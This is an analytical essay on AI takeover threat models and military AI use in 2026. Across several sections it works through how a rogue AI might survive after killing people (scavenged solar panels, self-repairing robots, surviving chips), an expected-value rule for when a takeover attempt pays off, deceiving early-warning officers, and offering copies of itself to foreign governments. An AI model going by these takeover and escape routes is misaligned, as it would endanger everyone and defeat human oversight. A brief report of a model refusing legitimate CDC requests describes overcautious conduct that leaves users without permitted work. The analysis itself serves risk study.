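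The date also depends on how many robots an AI would need. If production started at 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubled every year, the total ever built would pass 10 million in 2033 and a billion in 2040. If a few million durable robots would be enough, the date is therefore close to Cotra's, even with modest growth. Lee's longer forecast holds only if an AI needs more robots, production grows more slowly, or a design worth copying takes a long time to arrive.

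### People following an AI's instructions

Long before robots could do everything, an AI might get by with a limited number of people. Cotra describes a group who wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical work while the AI tells them what to do. The AI would supply the knowledge of a chip engineer or an electrician, so the workers would not need that expertise themselves.

Lee agrees that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He hopes people would not tolerate it, but many might accept the arrangement if it came as an ordinary job, since it could make them more productive. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, assuming workers who are twice as productive, organisations that run three times better and twice as many manual workers. Employers would therefore have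 a strong incentive to set up this kind of work themselves.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra suggested a thousand, or at any rate only thousands, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions, although he later said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His main reason is that the work is spread around the world. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that robots cannot. The same goes for logging sites, telephone poles and crawl spaces, so one compact town of helpers would not be enough.

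Suppose AI now depends on the work of 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If robots took over 99 percent of that work, 300,000 people would still have to do the rest. Robots would have to do 99.99 percent to bring the number down to 3,000. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of cases a decade ago and that nobody could predict how long the remaining fraction would take. But an AI whose only goal was survival could abandon most of the present economy, including every product it did not use, and might need far fewer than 30 million people to begin with.

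An AI that depends on millions of people to keep running needs something like a functioning society, and many of those people could refuse to work. Cotra points out that once it needs only hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She would like somebody to map every step needed to keep AI running, count the people at each one and track how the total shrinks, which would do more to settle the argument than another forecast.

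### Whether killing the maintainers would be suicide

AI Impacts uses this dependence to argue against sudden extinction. In a world like today's, an AI that killed everyone would also be killing itself, and an AI with long-term goals would want to survive to pursue them. It could not be confident of replacing its supply chain without first testing that it could do every job, since even a robot with perfect hands has to learn each skill.

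An AI might run those tests before it attacked, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid far more easily than they could detect a lie about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, but they are numerous and live in many countries. AI Impacts grants that none of this would deter an AI with no long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

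This is a good argument against an unprepared attack, but it overstates how much an AI would have to prove in advance. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that the post lacks the perspective of an AI trying to solve the problem. An AI would only need enough working hardware to last from the day people died until it could build a chip factory.

Critics of the suicide argument imagine one capable AI starting with only a chip, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and the robots could collect more panels and chips from houses and data centres. Each robot could repair the other, and together they could build new ones from scavenged parts. The AI would have no customers or competitors, so it could take its time.

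With present hardware, the initial setup would have to be somewhat larger. A server that can hold a large model draws about ten kilowatts. Solar panels average around a sixth of their rated output over a year, so the server would need about 150 ordinary panels, plus batteries for the night unless the AI stopped at dusk and restarted in the morning. That is still a small solar farm, and the server could run many copies of the AI.

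Chip failures would leave an AI more time than the five-to-seven-year figure suggests. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was using hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year, the equivalent of about 5,500 H100s would still work after 20 years, enough for nearly 700 servers. An AI that rested its chips and kept them cool might do better. It could also settle for simpler factories. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits with electrons, are much easier to build than the best lithography machines but far slower. A human company could not make money that way, but an AI with decades to spare could build a great many.

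The robots are the weakest part of this scenario. On average, each one has to build more than one successor before it wears out. If each robot builds one a year, the population grows if robots last two years but dies out if they last six months. No robot today comes close to building another from scrap without help. The AI would also have to disconnect its panels from the failing grid and get its robots working within days, so it would need to prepare everything beforehand. AI Impacts hopes that people would notice such preparations, but that is less likely here because a few robots at a solar farm would be much easier to hide than a chip industry.

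An AI might also take a bad gamble if the alternative looked worse. If it expected a 90 percent chance of being shut down by people, accepting a 20 percent chance of surviving without them would double its odds. The argument that eliminating people would be suicide for an AI is therefore strongest when the AI doesn't expect to be shut down.

An AI that already had lasting control would not have to gamble. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that it could take as long as it liked, up to billions of years. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a quicker version, in which an AI secretly rules one country through human puppets, spends about a year building robots there, and then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. A year looks far too short, because the scenario needs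 robot industry on the scale of the world economy, and if the number of robots doubled yearly, there would be only twice as many by the end. A longer build-up would give other countries more time to discover it.

### When dependence would restrain a powerful AI

Dependence on people might also give an AI a reason to keep them alive and working. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses standard economics to model a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. If a government can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm it prevents, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI limits its theft to keep them.

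In a harsher case, one AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. Each period, it can take everything or take a share, which Thompson calls a tax. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, T what it gets from the tax each period, and s the smaller amount it could take in every later period after ruining people's reason to produce. The AI's discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it places now on one unit of zinc next period. Taxing for ever is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) and taking everything is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ), so the AI prefers the tax when

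δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold for δ is 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. For an AI with δ = 0.9, the tax is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190, so the AI holds back. At δ = 0.5, the tax is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers favour as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive. But an AI's patience also depends on how secure its hold on power is. If the AI with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 thought it had a 40 percent chance of losing power each period, its effective discount factor would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, below the threshold. An AI that feared a rival or a successful human revolt might therefore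 take what it could right away.

In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, since the AI cannot take zinc, for example, that nobody has produced. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Limiting production requires people to cooperate and to refuse work even under threat, which would be hard for eight billion people to do.

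An AI that could keep itself running without people would have less reason to hold back. If robots could take over the mines after people had gone, the AI would lose less by ruining human production, so s would rise. In the example, the threshold rises to about 0.86 at s = 30 and reaches 1 at s = 40, where no amount of patience makes the AI hold back. Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might still leave some work to people because its own computing power would have better uses. Their work would then have some value to the AI, but it might not be worth the land and energy needed to keep them alive.

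Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI separately and thinks it would have little reason to steal. He thinks it might still cause great harm as a side effect, but that people might then be able to pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them. It might also want land, sunlight or ore, which people could not withhold by refusing to work. Thompson's model is more convincing for an AI that still needs workers, but even then the AI would have much more reason to keep people alive than to leave them free. Thompson accepts that his rational autocrat could be a slave-owner that provides food, healthcare and education because healthy slaves produce more.

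## How a military AI changes the argument

An AI in charge of weapons would still depend on people to maintain them, but an armed force already employs those people. The force also has most of the other things that sceptics say a rogue AI would lack.

### What an armed force supplies

A military AI would work for a government that already owns weapons and pays for the AI's computers with taxes, so the AI would not have to fund itself. Noema's *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because the AI would first have to overcome many physical limits. Armed forces have already overcome some of those limits for their own purposes.

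A military programme can also provide secrecy. Lee doubts that an AI could quietly bring together engineers, money and laboratories, but states have done this. Most of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were building. An AI inside a classified programme would be hidden from journalists and outside researchers without having to hide itself. However, its own operators could still see it, and secret programmes leak, as when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

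How much access a military AI has depends on its job. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, listed five functions that an advanced one would probably combine:

- planning how to win a war
- directing units such as drones, ships and nuclear weapons
- running nuclear early warning and retaliation
- designing and manufacturing new weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks

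They think each could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improved itself. A planner might advise striking first, for example, or a warning system might raise a false alarm that officers could not recognise as false. A hostile AI in the same job could cause these failures on purpose. An early-warning AI would not need to control any missiles if it could convince the people who do that an attack was under way. Persuading them would be much easier for it than for a stranger on the internet, because their job is to act on its warnings.

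The AI has access to all of this but doesn't own it, so commanders can withdraw that access. Whether they could do so in time depends on how quickly the AI can act and whether its weapons need a person's help to fire.

### Four versions of the military counterexample

People use "military AI" to mean at least four scenarios, and these affect Lee's argument differently. His premises were that global harm requires physical resources (premise 1), that a rogue AI starts with none (premise 2), and that it could not gather them quickly or secretly, or keep control of what others built for it (premise 3).

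| Version | Effect on the premises | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A military AI departs from its orders | Premise 2 is false, and the AI has little left to gather | Weapons respond to the AI before people can override it |
| A civilian AI gains access to military systems | Premise 2 holds, but premise 3 fails because the AI takes over existing weapons | The AI can get in, and the weapons obey the system it reaches |
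| An AI builds its own arms | Premise 2 holds, so premise 3 has to be false | The AI can obtain factories or laboratories and nobody stops it |
| An obedient AI serves people who intend harm | Premises 2 and 3 do not apply, because the AI is not rogue | People with resources have a harmful aim, and the AI carries it out |

Premise 1 survives in every case. The versions differ over where the physical resources come from.

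A military AI that departs from its orders is the most direct counterexample. It would be more like the crew of the plane that carried the atomic bomb, who did not own the bomb but had physical control of it, than like Lee's example of Leo Szilard, who had the idea for the bomb but no say in its use. The AI would keep this control only while people went on loading, refuelling and repairing its weapons, or until it had done what it wanted.

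A civilian AI would first have to break into a military network. The intrusions of 2026 show that models can enter poorly defended company networks, but no model in those cases reached a weapon. Even that access would not be enough if a person had to arm and fire the weapon by hand. This version of the argument therefore depends on an armed force having already connected its weapons to software.

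A foreign government might also choose to give an AI access to its computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. It would choose governments with little to lose. One such government could be worth more to it than thousands of individual recruits, and a few servers would be enough to start. But the government would have good reason to distrust an AI that had just deserted its last owner, and would control the AI's power supply.

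The argument is weakest when it assumes that the AI builds its own weapons, because such an AI would face nearly all the obstacles that Lee describes. Turchin and Denkenberger report an argument by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy that an AI would probably avoid building military infrastructure because doing so would make it highly visible. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that it would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small and sophisticated, perhaps a biological weapon. An AI that builds its own weapons is therefore most plausible when a single laboratory could make them.

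### Why an ambitious AI would seek military power

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help an AI whatever its final goal. Bostrom later drew up a similar list, which includes self-improvement and better technology. Turchin and Denkenberger build on Omohundro's argument by adding military power to these goals.

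The argument starts with an AI whose goal has no limits in space or time, or at least covers the whole Earth. Such a goal will conflict with what others want, and they may be able to stop the AI. Its owners could switch it off, governments could attack it, and other developers could build a rival AI. A rival might also already exist. The AI will therefore do better at almost any goal of this kind if it can defeat or coerce them all.

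The reasoning applies even to an AI with good intentions. An AI that wanted to protect everyone from dangerous AIs would have to reach everyone and stop every dangerous AI. Even an AI that did not normally maximise anything would have to act like a military planner until the contest was over, or lose to an AI that did. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime. They expect an AI with no wish for world domination to have little effect on world events. That conclusion seems hasty, because an AI that wanted only to kill the people of one city would not need to dominate anything.

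They define militarisation very broadly, as creating the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating, together with a strategy for winning. Wiping a competitor's hard drives would count, as would phoning its researchers late at night to intimidate them. This breadth makes their conclusion easier to accept but less informative, since an AI could "militarise" without using missiles or other conventional weapons.

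How destructive the weapons would be depends on the AI's rivals and on how fast AI improves. If one AI got far ahead of the rest, it might win by subtle means, such as software or microscopic machines, and people might hardly notice a war. If progress were slower, several AIs of similar strength would exist at once. None could win as easily, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to invest more in destructive hardware. They also think an early AI, with little time or foresight, would prefer crude plans such as provoking a nuclear war, because planning these takes less computation.

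They illustrate the question of rivals with a simple model. If *n* teams each succeed at a random moment within the same year, the average gap between the first success and the second is

1 ÷ (n + 1) years

With 1,000 teams, the average gap is just under nine hours, close to their figure of about eight. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build a general intelligence. With ten serious teams, the gap would average 33 days, and with four it would average 73. Whether a month is a long lead depends on how fast the leader then improves. Bostrom expects the leader to pull further ahead, while Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence slows as it continues, which would let the others catch up. Leading models are now a few months apart, which suggests a world of several rivals, where the pressure to arm would be greater.

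Turchin and Denkenberger expect this drive to merge with national defence, partly because rebellion is difficult. An AI that turned on its owners early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small, mobile program, but self-improvement takes a larger one and a long period of undisturbed work. An AI whose owners wanted it to succeed would not need to escape, and they would restart it if it broke down. AIs that cooperate with their owners should therefore advance faster than those that rebel. The owners most likely to help an AI gain power in the outside world are those who want that power themselves, such as armed forces. The AI might still turn on them after they had won together.

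Defence organisations are also moving towards AI. Turchin and Denkenberger expect armies that begin with drones to hand over logistics, targeting and strategic planning to AI as the technology improves. They note that armed forces rarely pay for basic research but have sometimes taken up a promising technology and developed it very quickly, as with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s.

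An early version of the idea appears in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem. A character predicts that the nuclear arms race will become a race between two strategic computers, each of which first demands to be made bigger. A parliament that stops to debate the cost lets the other side get ahead, so it eventually loses its power to decide. In Lem's story, people give up control because they fear each other, without either machine having to seize it.

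### Wanting weapons and having them

Even if Turchin and Denkenberger are completely right about what an ambitious AI would want, premises 2 and 3 could still be true, because an AI could want an army without being able to get one. The merger of AI with national defence is the part of their case that answers Lee, because the state would then supply the means. But the merger is a forecast about what governments will do, and it does not follow from an AI's goals.

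The evidence for the forecast is mixed so far. Private companies still develop the strongest models, much as they did in 2018. However, in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues expect states that want influence to commission the most powerful systems, and they expect states that hold back to lose influence. A government could get such a system without seizing a company, by buying the company's model and connecting it to military systems.

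A lack of means can also weaken the motive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the objection that disempowering humanity might cost an AI more than it gained. They reply that the gain would be very large and that a sufficiently superior AI would find the job easy, and therefore cheap. But how easy it would be is exactly what Lee disputes. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful attempt to take power and lose L from a failed one, because people would shut it down. If p is its chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

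p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

An AI that would gain nine times as much from a successful attack as it would lose from a failed one has reason to attack only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. With a 2 percent chance, it would do better to keep working quietly. If a military then connected it to weapons that raised its chance to 20 percent, it would have a reason to attack even though its goals had not changed. These numbers are invented, but they show how giving an AI the means to attack could make a previously harmless preference dangerous.

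A military AI would still have only one country's weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a military AI could start a nuclear war much more easily than it could win one. That would be a serious problem for an AI whose goal was to rule, but not for one whose only goal was destruction.

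### People who intend harm

An AI can be dangerous without disobeying anyone. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against doubting AI risk. He writes that a sceptic can question any particular way an AI might go wrong by accident, but that "nothing could be done" to stop somebody from building a dangerous one on purpose.

This is an overstatement, because the builder would need computing power and a capable model, and the intended victims would have AI systems too. Yampolskiy's point shows that some AIs will probably have harmful aims, but not that they will have the means to carry them out. He lists ways for software to affect the physical world, such as hired help and DNA synthesis, but a lone attacker would have to obtain these much as a rogue AI would. A government that meant harm would start with far more resources.

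The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people are a greater danger than AIs that develop harmful aims of their own. Several rulers have killed millions of people, and we can expect more such rulers without a theory of machine motivation. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, also argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give, rather than its escape from control. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

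Lee's argument is about rogue AI, so it was not meant to cover a military AI that obeys people. He concludes that an AI's reach will be small as long as people stay in control of the physical world. With an obedient AI, people would stay in control, and the danger would come from how they used it.

A sceptic could reply that this is ordinary war or tyranny with better weapons. Yampolskiy thinks it would be worse, because a more intelligent enemy would be harder to beat with human resources and might find unexpected methods. That may be true of future systems, but an AI of ordinary ability could also make a large difference by obeying orders. A dictator needs many accomplices, the same difficulty Lee raises for an AI. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officers can warn the victims, and pilots can defect. If machines did this work, a much smaller group could carry out an atrocity, and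 fewer people could stop it.

Turchin and Denkenberger add that the people most likely to use AI in this way are those who like risk and want power, because cautious people would hesitate to launch a system that might take over the world. An AI that obeyed such a person perfectly would still be dangerous to everyone else. They also imagine two obedient military AIs on opposite sides of a war, each ordered to kill the other side's population. Together, they could do as much harm as a single AI whose goal was to kill everyone.

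### How alignment can make misuse easier

Researchers call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment is dangerous whether it succeeds or fails. A very capable misaligned AI might take power for itself, while an aligned one would give great power to whoever directed it. People who want to misuse an AI need it to be fairly well aligned, because they cannot carry out a long plan through a system that ignores their instructions. Techniques that reduce the danger of takeover may therefore increase the danger of misuse.

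They do not think this trade-off is inevitable, because it depends partly on whose wishes the AI serves. An AI that serves one group may disregard everyone else. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, but that might not last, because the same techniques can realign the AI later. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. These raters can reward refusing a harmful request or complying with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. Skilled staff at the developer could do this, and a government might force them to.

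They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match what a group wants at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI keeps up as the group's wishes change. Dynamic alignment gives people more room for misuse, since they can direct the AI through a plan with many steps. An armed force would also want dynamic alignment, because its orders change constantly. Many safety researchers favour corrigible AI, which people can correct after deploying it, but whoever seized control of such an AI could redirect it just as easily.

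A developer could train a military AI to refuse certain orders, such as an order to attack civilians. That would make it less useful to a tyrant, but its commanders might find it hard to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction or the start of a revolt. An armed force that feared a rogue AI would have reason to train such refusals out, which would leave human officers as the main check on unlawful orders.

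Some measures should reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing competition between developers, having independent experts assess risks before deployment, and making developers liable for harm. They expect such social measures to involve the trade-off less often than technical ones. These measures seem easier to apply to companies than to armed forces, which work in secret and are often exempt from civilian rules. Rivalry between states also gives each a reason to accept less oversight than it would otherwise want.

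### The Skynet comparison

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the United States puts an AI called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences and removes humans from the decisions. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia so that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home.

The film is right about access, because the government has already given Skynet everything it needs for the attack. Skynet also doesn't need enough missiles to kill all its enemies, since another country's missiles kill some of them. The film is much less plausible when Skynet goes on to build an army of robots in a ruined country, which would require a self-sufficiency that no AI is close to having.

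Turchin and Denkenberger regret that AI safety researchers came to regard the Skynet example as vulgar. They think this led people to underestimate the danger from a powerful AI that is created by an existing military organisation and never improves itself. Yampolskiy similarly writes that literal Terminators are of little concern to safety researchers but that weaponised AI is a serious challenge.

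Some people who worry about AI think the film overstates the importance of Skynet's military role. They argue that if Skynet had been running on Amazon's ordinary cloud servers, poor computer security would have let it reach the same outcome after a brief delay, and that a civilian robot could pick up a gun. In their view, the danger arises when somebody creates an AI that can devise and carry out such a plan, and keeping it away from the armed forces adds only a small obstacle.

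The reply is right that a civilian label offers little protection, and the intrusions of 2026 make it more believable. But the delay would be brief only if the AI could reach a computer that controlled the missiles. If two officers had to turn keys by hand, either a civilian or a military AI would have to deceive them. Like the original, a civilian Skynet therefore depends on a decision to let software launch the weapons. It would also have to get through more barriers than a military AI, and its operators or the military might notice it at each one.

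An AI that took over a missile submarine could also do far more harm than one that took over a cargo ship, because it might have enough warheads to destroy a country. A government has little reason to take that risk with submarines. They are hard to find, so their missiles can survive a first strike and do not have to be launched within minutes. Software that decided faster than a human crew would therefore add very little to the deterrent.

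## What armed forces let AI systems do in 2026

A military AI could use whatever its commanders have connected it to without stealing or breaking into anything. Armed forces already use AI for jobs from filling in travel forms to picking the object a drone will try to hit. The table orders these jobs by how much access they give the system, and ends with one that no government admits to giving to AI.

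| Job | What the system can read | What it can set in motion | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Unclassified files, some of them sensitive | Drafts and answers | Decides what to do with the text |
| Classified analysis | Secret reports, video, radar and intercepted signals | Labels, summaries and warnings | Checks the result |
| Proposing targets | The same, plus the positions of friendly forces | A ranked list of strikes | Picks one and orders it |
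| Choosing targets | The weapon's own camera and stored images | The explosive it carries | Sets the area and kind of target, then launches |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Data from warning sensors | Nothing, on the public evidence | Decides whether to launch |

### Office work

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial language models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon wants staff to use ChatGPT for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

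The models return text, and a person decides what to do with it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox. The official got as much done in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude, as in four hours on government systems. These restrictions may not last, since Pentagon staff were already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July. For now, a hostile AI on GenAI.mil could mislead many people but could not direct weapons.

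### Classified analysis

The Pentagon's best-known AI system for secret work is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Human analysts then check the labels.

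In Maven, language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what an enemy may intend. They mostly provide information, though one tool can automatically send allies intelligence that has been cleared for release. Every American regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS infers from Maven's growth that it has about 80,000 users.

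Claude was the first leading language model on these classified networks, and American forces reportedly used it through Maven in this year's war with Iran. The Pentagon has since been removing it. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other companies' models and Maven had switched months earlier. He expected the rest to move by the end of the month. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

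### The dispute over usage limits

The Pentagon removed Claude after a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

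The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war.

Both sides had a serious case. An elected government, unlike a company, has to answer for how it fights. But the company that trained a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. Amodei's point about reliability supports a limit only until models improve, while his point about surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

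In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

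On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

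Evidence in Judge Lin's order shows that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see what users ask, change the model or turn it off. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The government first claimed that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models, then backed away from the claim.

The military therefore has to monitor the AI system and stop it when necessary, as a developer does on its own machines. It may be slow to switch off a system that acts suspiciously if it is relying on that system in a war.

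The appeals court's worry about sudden shutdowns therefore makes more sense for refusals trained into a model than for a remote switch. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a more suitable version. An armed force that fears such refusals in battle has a reason to buy models that refuse less.

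### Proposing targets

Users can also order strikes on detected targets through Maven. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user clicks on a target the AI has found and sees which aircraft or other weapons could reach it. The software compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same system and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the data between them.

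Targeting with Maven takes far fewer people than older methods did. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command said only that the assault was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, so the tenfold figure probably measures something narrower than the number of targets American forces could hit in a day.

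A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked each one. A cell of 20 people working in two shifts would have 240 working hours a day, or about 14 minutes per target. A cell of 2,000 would have 24 working hours per target. In practice, several teams would have shared the work, and many of the targets had probably been on lists for years. Still, the calculation shows how little time people can spend on each target while formally approving every strike.

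Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it knows only what the software shows. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Maven has improved a great deal since. But the Brennan Center also warns that language models can make a false analysis sound persuasive, so commanders are more likely to accept it under the pressure of war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the technology may end up determining decisions because people and machines work at such different speeds.

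The Pentagon's newest tool, Agent Network, increases that pressure. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. According to the press release, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the tool with three regional commands. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision.

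Even so, the agents have more influence than a system that waits for questions, because they help determine what a commander hears about. A hostile AI in that position could not fire anything, but it could leave out the evidence that a building was a school, or report preparations for an attack that nobody was planning. A commander could catch this by checking a source the agents had not handled, but a tool that saves time by combining all the sources makes such checks less likely.

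Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports doubts about whether the agents are ready. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and so must fail at tasks that need more. The argument is weaker for agents, which can spend more tokens on a hard task or hand it to ordinary software. Many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, and a defence intelligence official said tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. According to Defense One, governing them all will be nearly impossible.

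Britain is working on a similar system. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Much less is public about China. Its armed forces have advertised for AI that could help plan operations and find targets. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and could reportedly carry out support tasks by itself. This is evidence of ambition, but it reveals little about what Chinese units use.

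### Choosing targets

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, but the crew stay beside it and can turn it off. Drones that hunt for targets far from their operators are newer.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined its wreckage and that of similar drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence:

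- The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers, called Jetson Orin, inside the drones.
- The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored images of the terrain and the code for the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

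Reports differ on whether the AI chose what the drone struck. According to Meduza, an operator is believed to send such a drone to a place such as a petrol station, and near the end the drone picks an object there, such as a propane tank. The Insider adds that this drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching a tank. Together, the accounts indicate that people chose the petrol station and the AI searched it for propane tanks, but the drone missed.

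Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That description applies to the last part of the flight but not to the whole attack, because people had chosen the place and the kind of target.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering. What the software was doing in its last seconds is less certain. All the investigators came from one side of the war, and the wreckage The New York Times photographed came from two other drones. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its products. They cost a few hundred dollars, and the company says it cannot trace every one that resellers sell.

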